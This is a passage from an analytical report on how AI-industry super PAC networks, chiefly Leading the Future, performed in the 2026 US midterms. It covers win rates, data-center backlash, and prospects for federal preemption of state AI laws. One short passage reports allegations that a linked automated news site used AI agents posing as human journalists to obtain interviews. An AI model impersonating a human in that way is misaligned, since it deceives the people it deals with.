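| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Primary | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
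| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $310,000 | After late June | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

These percentages come from the morning after the election, so the certified results may differ slightly.

Montana's 1st District was on White's list of undecided races that morning, and the Associated Press had not called it. But Flint had already conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag, and the election forecaster Decision Desk HQ had projected Forstag as the winner. When the network promised to help Flint in April, Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. The network treated it as a seat where only the primary mattered, and spent nothing more to support Flint after he won the nomination.

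The network also helped Buckhout win a crowded primary in March and then spent nothing more on her. During the general election, Guardrails Alliance, which favours stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her, about $100,000 more than the network had spent supporting her. She conceded to the incumbent, Don Davis. White listed the race under "mixed results" because AI committees had taken opposite sides, but it was a loss for this network.

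Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, beat Scott Singer. Defending Our Values, the rival Public First network's committee for Republicans, spent $857,426 supporting Singer, nearly three times the $309,574 that Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz. The Moskowitz figure comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which covers spending to 1 December. Sataua's count was $259,574, exactly $50,000 less, and probably missed one payment.

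California's 34th District was also undecided on 4 November, but it doesn't belong in the network's spending record. The network announced its support for the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in April, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, but he is not on Transformer's list of the Democrats on whom Think Big spent money. Any help the network gave him must have taken a form that its super PACs did not have to report, such as issue advertising by its nonprofit.

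The last undecided race on White's list, Michigan's 4th District, was a cryptocurrency race. Bill Huizenga, the Republican whom Fairshake supported there, lost.

### Losses that belong to other committees

Headlines about AI money losing the midterms covered several groups with different aims. A conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future, which is not part of the network, supported four Republican Senate candidates who lost:

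- Mike Rogers in Michigan, with just over $1 million
- Susan Collins in Maine, with $810,000
- Ashley Hinson in Iowa, with $171,000
- Roger Marshall in Kansas, with $81,000

The Public First network had losses too. Besides Singer, it spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in Alabama's 2nd District. Its successes included the defeat of Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado whom it had spent $600,000 to oppose. According to Stan's summary of Sataua's findings, most Republicans supported by either side of the AI industry lost. That is consistent with the network's results, but it describes both networks together.

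The combined totals for crypto and AI committees are even less useful for judging this network. By White's count, these committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning of 4 November. More than $64 million of the money on the losing side was cryptocurrency spending on the Ohio Senate race. The network's spending on Graham and Buckhout made up about 5 percent of the $103 million total.

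The totals also misrepresent how the network spread its money. White found that nearly three-quarters of the two industries' money went to competitive races, but the network put less than 20 percent of its own money into such races, even counting its primary spending for Feely, Flint and Buckhout.

### The safe seats

White found that the two industries' super PACs "went undefeated" in races their candidates had been certain to win, so the network lost none of those races. One of the winners was Ritchie Torres, the New York Democrat on whom Think Big had spent $1.1 million before his primary. White's tracker recorded a call in his race at 9:15 on election night.

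The claim is less certain for candidates the network helped only in a primary. White's chart of cryptocurrency spending shows four races in safe or likely seats where the industry's candidate won the primary and then lost in November. Some of the network's nominees could have lost the same way, and Flint did, in a district that had looked safe in April.

Think Big's later spending went mostly to Democrats outside White's list of competitive races. Transformer's figures include five who do not appear in the log of filings up to 22 June:

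| Candidate | State | Think Big's support |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Stanton | Arizona | $652,000 |
| Emilia Sykes | Ohio | $389,000 |
| Steven Horsford | Nevada | $374,000 |
| Jeremy Moss | Michigan | $295,000 |
| Marilyn Strickland | Washington | $288,000 |

Ohio and Nevada had held their primaries before 22 June, so the money for Sykes and Horsford was for the general election. It is less clear which election the money for the other three was for, because their states held primaries in July or August.

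By July, the network had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $9.3 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. By December, it had spent another $3.4 million supporting Democrats and $9.5 million supporting Republicans. The five Democrats in the table account for $2 million of the Democratic increase, and Dan Koh, Joseph Morelle and Moskowitz account for most of the rest. Graham accounts for more than half of the Republican increase.

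Super PAC totals for safe seats can also be misleading. White's tracker shows $512,385 in super PAC support for Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who easily held his seat. None of that money came from Think Big, although the network had announced in April that it was supporting him and Gomez.

### State contests

The network's largest known spending on a state race was $3 million in support of Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. WYSU described Florida as a hotspot in the state-level fight over AI regulation, which may explain why a network that wanted a national law cared about the governor's race. The federal trackers leave out this race, so the network's published totals and the win rates below include neither the money nor the result.

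In May the network also endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The network said its nonprofit, Build American AI, would support them through "paid awareness campaigns". These were issue ads with no reported cost, so nobody outside the network can weigh the results by spending. Counting endorsements alone would treat a legislator who received one cheap online ad the same as one who received a large campaign.

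### How to score a super PAC

A win rate depends on which races count, whether each race has equal weight, and what to do with money spent in a primary.

Counting every candidate a group backed shows how many took office. Counting only those in competitive races gives a better idea of how the group did where its help might have mattered, but that count depends on when the races are rated. Flint's district was reliably Republican when the network spent its money and competitive by November. The final rating describes the general election more fairly, while the earlier one shows how safe the network thought the seat was when it spent.

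Counting candidates gives Moskowitz's $310,000 the same weight as Graham's $5 million. Weighting the results by dollars spent better shows whether the large bets succeeded, but one expensive race can dominate the total.

Flint won his primary and lost the general election. The $590,000 the network spent on his primary was therefore a success if the aim was to win that race, but a failure if the aim was to gain an ally in Congress. White's tracker scores primary money separately, against the result of the primary.

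Citation Needed lists 50 candidates on whom the Leading the Future network spent money. The network opposed only Alex Bores and spent $29.4 million supporting the other 49.

Of those 49, Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his primary, and Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost in November. If all the others won, including Feely, the network's win rate would be 45 out of 49, or 92 percent. The four losing candidates received $7.7 million, so 74 percent of the money the network spent supporting candidates would have gone to winners.

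In the four races that White considered competitive, Feely is the network's only possible winner. If he won, the network won one of the four, with $616,000 of the $6.9 million spent, or 9 percent, on the winning side. If he lost, both rates are zero.

Finally, excluding money spent in primaries removes Feely, Flint and Buckhout from the count, because the network spent nothing more on them after they won their nominations. That leaves only Graham, who lost.

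| What counts | If Feely won | If Feely lost |
|---|---|---|
| All supported candidates | 45 of 49 (92%) | 44 of 49 (90%) |
| All supporting money | 74% on winners | 72% on winners |
| White's competitive races | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 |
| Money for candidates in those races | 9% on winners | 0% |
| The same races plus Florida's 25th | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Competitive races, general election money only | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

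The first two rows are upper limits because they assume no other candidate lost. The dollar figures use the tracker's $5.2 million for Graham so that they match its total. Using $4.8 million would change them by only about a point.

If Bores's defeat counts as a success, the network's best possible record rises to 46 out of 50. That is still 92 percent of candidates, but the share of money spent on the winning side rises from 74 to 79 percent.

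These rates are all accurate, but they measure different things. The 92 percent is of very little use for judging the general election, because most of those candidates were in seats their party was going to win. The zero in the last row is based on one race, which is too few to show how the network usually performs in close contests. The one or none out of four is more informative about November, provided readers know the network stopped helping three of the four after their primaries.

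### Fairshake's 92 percent

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, also gave a win rate, telling the newsletter *Crypto In America* that Fairshake had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. Fairshake had claimed a 91 percent win rate in 2024 and presented it as evidence of what voters wanted.

White divided Fairshake's 2026 races by how likely its side was to win:

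| Type of race | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's side was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

White's total differs from Fairshake's by one race and two wins, which makes almost no difference to the rate.

Favourites made up 74 of Fairshake's 92 races, so it could have lost all 18 competitive races and still reported winning 80 percent. Adding more favourites would have raised the figure further, even if Fairshake did no better in the competitive races. This is White's main objection to the "back the winners" strategy.

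Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured in dollars. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. It lost three of its four competitive general election races, including the Ohio Senate race, which returned former senator Sherrod Brown to office two years after Fairshake took credit for removing him. It won the fourth, in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million opposing Dan Osborn, an independent running against Republican senator Pete Ricketts.

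Comparing Fairshake's 10 out of 18 with the network's one or none out of four would be unfair, because Fairshake's figure includes competitive primaries. Fairshake won only one of four competitive races in the general election, so it must have won nine of the other 14.

A closer comparison would combine the network's open primaries with its one competitive general election campaign. The network won five of the six primaries that looked open when it spent its money, but lost the general election in South Carolina. Its win rate across the seven contests was therefore 71 percent, compared with Fairshake's 56 percent. But only about 40 percent of its spending in those contests supported winners, because it spent almost as much supporting Graham as it did on the other six candidates combined. The comparison is rough, since White may have used a different test for an open primary, and one different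 result would change the network's rate by 14 points.

Leading the Future and Fairshake both did better in primaries than in competitive general elections, and each had its largest failure in a Senate race. But Fairshake took part in several major contests in November, while Leading the Future took part in only one.

### The network's measure of success

In the spring, WFMD quoted Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, as saying that it wanted lawmakers in Congress who understood AI's "enormous economic benefits" and the need for "a clear national framework". By April the network was claiming victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. The North Carolina claim looks weaker after November, because Buckhout, its only candidate in the state's March primaries, did not reach Congress.

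A supporter of the network could fairly argue that win rates in close races are the wrong test, because the industry needs votes in Congress and a member from a safe seat has the same vote as one from a battleground. Safe members also tend to stay longer, so their support may be worth more over time. On this view, losing South Carolina was expensive, but it deprived the network of only one of several dozen potential allies.

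White's criticism applies more to some of the safe-seat spending than to the rest. The network's $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, could hardly have changed who won in November. But its $960,000 for Jim Kingston went into an open primary in Georgia, and excluding him as an easy November winner would overlook that primary, where the money might have mattered.

But a count of winners can exaggerate how many allies the network gained. It includes incumbents who would have returned to Congress without the network's help, as well as candidates such as Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and Kevin Hern, whom Public First also supported.

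Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. That description fits the South Carolina race better than the network's overall record. Public First had an obvious interest in making the claim, as Fairshake's spokesman did in citing the 92 percent figure. On the morning after the election, White had predicted that the industries would tell "a very different story" from hers, and pointed out that they had done so after 2024 by counting candidates who were nearly certain to win.

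## Did the money change any results, or did it backfire?

The network's money probably didn't change who won any seat in November, although it may have decided one or two open primaries. Most of its candidates in close races were Republicans, and Republicans without its support lost close races too. Voters disliked data centers, but there is much less evidence that they knew or cared who paid for a candidate's ads. No published analysis has separated the effect of the network's money from the national swing to the Democrats, so the best available evidence is a rough comparison of races and earlier research on campaign advertising.

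### Three explanations for the losses

The ads may have failed to win votes, they may have driven voters away, or perhaps the candidates would have lost anyway. More than one of these can be true. Darline Graham could have lost some votes in South Carolina's Senate race because of AI money, even if she would have lost the race without it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
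| The money did not help | Candidates with the network's money did no better than similar candidates without it |
| The money hurt | They did worse, especially among voters who knew about the money |
| They would have lost anyway | Similar Republicans without the money lost after similar swings |

Before the New York primary, Molly White told Michigan Public that the AI groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether money could sway races. But in a proper experiment the network would have chosen its candidates at random. It mostly chose favourites, so their wins are weak evidence that the ads worked. Its one large general election campaign was for Graham, who was in a close race, and it spent more as election day approached. If it did so because she was in trouble, her defeat is weak evidence that the ads failed.

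### A bad year for Republicans

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped them win. But Republicans held the presidency, and the president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm. Since the Second World War, it had gained them only in 1998 and 2002. Jewish Insider's *Extreme candidates threaten to blunt a Democratic wave election* (2026) discussed a Democratic wave in April, months before the network began its general election campaign.

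President Trump was also unpopular. A YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters, published in Indivisible's *Only 10% of Voters Support Schumer as Senate Majority Leader* (2026), found that 39 percent viewed him favourably ten days after the election. Indivisible campaigns against Trump, but the survey was mainly about the Democrats' leadership. The war with Iran may also have reduced the Republican vote, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the president's unpopularity. An opinion article in City Journal argued that voters in both parties were angry at Washington, which hurts whichever party is in power.

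AI may have added to that unpopularity. In an October poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But few people in the same poll thought either party was better on AI, so the issue alone may not have moved many votes to the Democrats.

A candidate's party predicts the results very well. White listed 16 competitive races involving crypto or AI money. Republicans lost 13 of the 14 races left after excluding Arizona's 1st District, which was undecided the morning after the election, and California's 34th, where a Democratic incumbent faced a progressive challenger. The exception was Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts beat an independent. In all nine races that White counted as losses for the two industries, their committees had helped a Republican.

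This makes it hard to tell a backlash against tech money from a vote against Republicans. When the crypto industry lost several Illinois primaries in March, White thought the cause could be either a backlash or strong opponents. She later wrote that November "brought a clearer answer". But donors who mostly backed Republicans in close races would have lost most of those races in 2026 even if no voter had heard of the money.

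### Republicans with and without the network's money

If the network's money hurt its candidates, they should have lost more ground than other Republicans. The table below compares two of them with seven Republicans on White's list who had no reported money from the network. It shows how far each race shifted from 2024, starting from Trump's margin in the state for Senate races and the Republican candidate's margin for House races. "At least" marks races the Democrat won, where the shift must have been at least as large as the 2024 margin.

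| Race | Republican | Network's money | Republican margin in 2024 | Result in 2026 | Shift away from Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham | Runoff and general election | 17.9 points | Lost by 4.4 | 22.3 points |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall | None | 16.1 | Lost | At least 16.1 |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts | None | 20.5 | Won by 6.6 | 13.9 |
| Texas Senate | Ken Paxton | None | 13.7 | Lost | At least 13.7 |
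| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson | None | 13.2 | Lost | At least 13.2 |
| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted | None | 11.2 | Lost | At least 11.2 |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint | Primary only | 7.7 | Lost by 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Michigan 4th | Bill Huizenga | None | About 12 | Lost | At least 12 |
| Wisconsin 1st | Bryan Steil | None | About 10 | Lost | At least 10 |

The large shifts in races where the network spent nothing support the view that its candidates would have lost anyway. Kansas is the most useful comparison, because the AI industry spent only $81,000 there, through a conservative group outside the network. Marshall, a sitting senator, still lost a state that Trump had carried by 16 points.

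Flint's result looks ordinary, with little sign that the network's spending on his primary hurt him. His district moved by 13.5 points, compared with at least 10 to 12 points in Huizenga's and Steil's districts. Huizenga and Steil were incumbents, who usually do better than newcomers, while Flint was running for the first time.

Graham's result is harder to interpret. Her state moved about 8 points more than Nebraska, and perhaps several points more than Kansas or Texas, if those races were close. AI money could account for some of that difference, but her inexperience and the divisions in her own party could also have cost her a few points.

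The comparison has serious limits. It covers only nine races, and six of the shifts are minimums. All nine Republicans had some help from crypto or AI committees, including more than $64 million in Ohio, so the comparison does not include any Republicans without tech money. North Carolina's 1st District, where the network's candidate Laurie Buckhout also lost, is missing because legislators redrew it in 2025. A better study would cover every House and Senate race and adjust for incumbency, past results and both sides' spending. Even such a study might not find an effect, because the network backed so few candidates in close races.

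### What research on campaign ads suggests

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts one random group of voters but not another, and researchers compare which candidates the two groups prefer. The average effect on candidate preference in general elections was zero.

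They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day could change people's minds, but the effect faded. Campaigns could also win votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Most of the experiments tested home visits, phone calls or mail, so they are weaker evidence about television advertising.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied television directly in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. They covered elections from 2000 to 2018 for six offices, from president to state treasurer, and used two methods:

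- They followed the same places over time to see whether a candidate gained votes where their advertising advantage grew.
- They compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of advertising.

Both methods showed that television ads changed votes, with much larger effects in less prominent races than in presidential ones. The ads worked mainly by persuading people and less by getting a party's supporters to vote.

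The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Television ads can reach most of a state's voters, so they can matter in a close race even if they change very few minds. An experiment with a few thousand people can easily miss an effect that small.

Neither study gives much reason to expect that the network's money would have saved Graham. Television advertising helps the side that runs more of it, and by the end of June Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had raised more than twice what the network spent on Graham's general election campaign. The network's money also bought less airtime than the same sum would have bought for Andrews, because federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a station's lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election.

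Andrews's attacks on Graham over data centers fit Kalla and Broockman's second exception better. If Graham's position was unusually unpopular, Andrews's advertising could have worked by telling persuadable voters about it, even if the network had spent nothing.

Ads are more likely to sway voters in primaries, where people can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. A small effect can also decide a low-turnout contest. Just over 2,000 switched votes would have won Alex Bores his New York primary, while Graham would have needed tens of thousands.

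There is some evidence against this. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found small effects in both the primaries and the general election. But the presidential candidates were already famous, so the result is weaker evidence about someone like Chris Gober, whom many Texas primary voters may have first heard of in an ad.

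The network's money is therefore most likely to have mattered in open primaries, and it may have affected November by helping to choose the nominee. Buckhout had already lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, in 2024. If the network's $509,000 secured her a second nomination, it may have kept out a stronger Republican. No one can know whether another nominee would have made up her three-point deficit, but a win rate that counts her primary as a success leaves out that possibility.

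### Voters against data centers

The best evidence of public hostility comes from local ballot measures. Trapnell (2026) counted 41 measures on data centers in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and voters supported restrictions in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Granville, Piqua, Urbana and other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts.

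Those votes don't show what the whole country thinks. Two-thirds of the measures were in two states, and a community is more likely to hold such a vote when many residents already object to a project. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond those communities. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

The votes also weren't about the law the network wanted. According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. A voter could reject a data center for those reasons and have no opinion on whether Congress should override state AI laws. The same voter could also support Republicans, and Piqua and Urbana are in counties Trump carried by wide margins in 2024.

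Democrats still tried to turn the issue against Republican candidates. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico, who won the Senate race, proposed ending a data center sales tax exemption that a research group expects to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor, called for a moratorium on building data centers, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

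The network supported neither Husted nor Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent. Democrats could attack a Republican over data centers without that support, so the success of such attacks would not show that the network's money had backfired. In South Carolina, the money may have made the attack easier, because the nickname "Data Center Darline" was more convincing for a candidate who had help from Building the Future, the network's pro-data-center committee.

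*Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an essay in In These Times by two organisers from Make the Road Action, makes a broader case for a backlash. Their group campaigned door to door in several states. They cite a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 percent of voters called data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress. They also report that more than 77 percent of the voters they surveyed in part of Pennsylvania were worried about data center growth.

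The 56 percent figure doesn't necessarily contradict the Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. People can call data centers important when a pollster asks about them and still care more about prices or health care. Data centers also affect electricity bills, so voters may not think of them as an AI issue.

Many of the essay's examples have simpler explanations. The essay says two Pennsylvania Republicans, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan, lost partly because they supported AI and data centers. Each had won by less than two points in 2024, so a small national swing would have been enough to beat them. The essay also says six of the eight members of Congress who received the most from Palantir executives lost. Donors often give most to members in close races, who are more likely to lose even if nobody objects to the money.

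### How many voters knew about the money?

The polling company Public First, which is separate from the political network of that name, surveyed 2,035 adults for Politico in April 2026. Only 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future, according to Guavy, and 3 percent had heard of Fairshake.

If awareness of the network had also been 9 percent in South Carolina, its involvement could have lost Graham the race only if about a quarter of the people who had heard of it switched to Andrews because of it. That is unlikely, since many of them would have supported Andrews anyway. But awareness was probably higher by November, after the fight over Bores and months of Democratic ads about technology companies. Voters could also have switched after hearing only that AI or data center companies were helping Graham, without knowing the network's name.

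Polls suggest that news of AI industry support could hurt a candidate. In Politico's poll, hypothetical candidates did worse when respondents learned that a group seeking looser AI rules supported them, according to *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), Viral Trends Report's repost of Politico's story. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that voters viewed AI money even more negatively than money from AIPAC.

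But people are poor judges of what affects their own votes. Sarah Longwell, who runs voter focus groups, said in Political Wire's *Trump’s Taxpayer-Funded Ad Bombs in Focus Group* (2026) that voters always claim to hate political ads, "And yet they work."

Publicity about the money did not always lead to defeat, either. According to Fortune (2026), the AI and crypto committees became a "lightning rod" in the Illinois primaries, even though their ads rarely referred to their industries. Melissa Bean, whom the network backed, still won her primary.

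### Influencers and fake accounts

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, also drew bad publicity for its paid influencers and for fake accounts that The Midas Project linked to it. Some of the influencers presented Chinese AI as a threat, while one of the fake accounts, @JonathanDoomer, posed as an AI critic and posted pro-China messages. Politico later described it as a strawman of the network's opponents.

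In April 2026 a Model Republic investigation also linked Leading the Future to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site. The site allegedly used AI agents posing as human journalists to get interviews, and its articles closely matched the network's views on regulation.

These reports gave critics good reason to distrust the network, but there is no evidence that they changed an election. For the reports to affect their votes, voters would have had to hear about the accounts or the news site and connect them with a particular candidate. People who followed the AI industry were much more likely to do so than the average voter in Montana or South Carolina.

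### Were voters judging AI policy?

The rival Public First network, which wanted stronger AI safeguards, provides a rough test. If voters were choosing candidates by their positions on AI regulation, the network's candidates should have done well whatever their party. If voters were voting against Republicans, the Republicans it supported should have struggled too.

| Race | Public First's side | Result | Which explanation fits? |
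|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 25th | For Scott Singer (R) | Singer lost | Party |
| Alabama 2nd | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost | Party |
| Nebraska Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won | AI policy |
| Colorado 8th | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost | Both |

Florida is the clearest case because the two networks backed opposing sides there, and Public First's candidate lost even though Public First spent nearly three times as much. In Alabama, Marques lost although the new district lines favoured Republicans. Nebraska is weak evidence for the AI policy explanation because Ricketts was an incumbent in a state that Trump had carried by more than 20 points.

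The Colorado result is also consistent with voters wanting stronger AI rules. Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans, had received $977,000 in his primary from Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back. But Evans had won by less than a point in 2024, so he was likely to lose anyway in a good year for Democrats.

Voters may not have known which policies each network supported. Both networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Their policies also overlapped, since both supported some safeguards and wanted to protect children online, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The results therefore suggest that voters weren't choosing between the networks' policies, though some may still have voted based on a candidate's own position on data centers.

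Jimmy Gomez's loss in California's 34th District isn't clear evidence that the money backfired, although he is a Democrat and a national swing against Republicans can't explain it. The In These Times essay describes him as a pro-tech Democrat and notes that Punchbowl News called the race an "AI proxy battle", but the network's super PACs reported no spending on it. Gomez had also beaten another progressive challenger by less than three points in 2022, before either AI network existed.

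## What do the results mean for AI legislation and for the network?

The election made it much less likely that Congress will override state AI laws without replacing them with strict federal rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and the senators competing to lead the party are under pressure to regulate AI quickly. Congress could still override state laws as part of a deal, and the network will have allies in both parties when Congress negotiates one. Five weeks after the vote, it is too early to know whether lawmakers fear the network less.

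### How a super PAC can lose close races and keep its influence

The network lost in close races, but most of the candidates it backed won safe seats. A candidate who got $600,000 of help in a primary will probably take a call from the people who paid for it. That gives the network a chance to make its case and suggest wording while a committee drafts a bill, when few voters are paying attention.

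The attack on Alex Bores may also have discouraged some legislators from working on AI legislation. This effect is hard to measure because it consists mostly of bills that legislators never introduce.

The precedent is the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent money on the 2024 elections. CNBC noted that Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) and made progress on a second bill that large crypto companies wanted. President Trump also supported the stablecoin law, so the money was not the only cause.

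A politician's goodwill toward one industry doesn't always extend to another. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called in December 2026 for an immediate pause on building data centers and developing advanced AI models. The crypto industry had helped elect her two years earlier. She may still support crypto, but that is little help to crypto investors who also have money in AI.

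### Preemption in Congress since 2025

Supporters of preemption tried twice in 2025 to attach it to a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass. They first tried the summer budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Senators voted almost unanimously to remove its ten-year ban on state AI laws.

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump promoted the idea on social media, warning that state overregulation threatened AI investment, according to Alvarez (2025), writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it but said Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to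 Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed both failures on the same mistake, which was trying to block state laws without a meaningful federal standard. The proposals of 2026 offered more in return:

| Date | Proposal | What it offered in place of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | Nothing |
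| November 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | No meaningful federal standard |
| March 2026 | White House roadmap | A federal framework with some safeguards |
| June 2026 | Draft by Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Federal rules, with state laws overridden for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Obernolte | Independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments for the largest developers |

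Even the milder versions faced resistance. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave the White House plan "long odds" of passing that year. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within a week, a leading House Democrat undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between those willing to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

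The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, with requirements based on developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This resembles the "broad, national, consistent framework" that the network's co-leader Josh Vlasto described to CNBC that month. But mandatory outside audits are very different from the ten-year ban that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported in 2025.

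The election results can't explain this movement, which happened months earlier. The network's money might have encouraged some members to negotiate, but the two defeats of 2025 are enough to explain the movement, because they showed Republicans that they could not get preemption without offering something in return.

### The session before January

Republicans still control both chambers of the outgoing Congress, which sits until 3 January. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

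Expectations for this Congress were already low. In late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Republicans would normally need several Democratic votes to pass preemption in the Senate, and the election gave those Democrats a reason to wait because they can expect better terms in a few weeks.

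Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is still working on the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicted that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

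### What Senate Democrats are proposing

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, for the job of majority leader, and AI has become part of the contest. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he called for outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

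Van Hollen replied with a plan four days later. He promised to move bipartisan bills through the Senate, including measures to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the risks their products create. He also wants stronger export controls and a joint committee on AI, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

Schumer led an earlier attempt at AI legislation in 2023, when he was majority leader. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) supported his aim of a bipartisan law but criticised him for doing much of the work in private. Private meetings tend to suit groups that already have access. Vlasto used to be Schumer's press secretary, which may help him get Schumer to listen but doesn't show that Schumer would favour the network.

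Hickenlooper's letter doesn't mention state AI laws, and preemption is not among the main points of Van Hollen's plan as Giella reported it. The new majority seems to be discussing how strict federal rules should be before deciding whether states may go further.

Democrats can't settle either question alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Senate Republicans. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto creates an opening for lighter rules.

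The obvious deal would give Trump preemption of state AI laws and give Democrats federal safeguards, and neither side has ruled it out. In July, Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, objected only to "preempting with nothing". He also pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a federal minimum, which is weaker than full preemption because states can add stricter rules. Even Brad Carson, who leads the rival Public First network, accepted that preemption would be natural if the federal government adopted a comprehensive law.

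The network could therefore get its single national law from a Congress it did not want, but probably with stricter rules than it would have chosen. The deal could also fail, either because Democrats prefer to keep the state laws and hope for a Democratic president in 2029, or because Republicans decide that a national law is not worth accepting audits and liability.

### Where the members it backed stand

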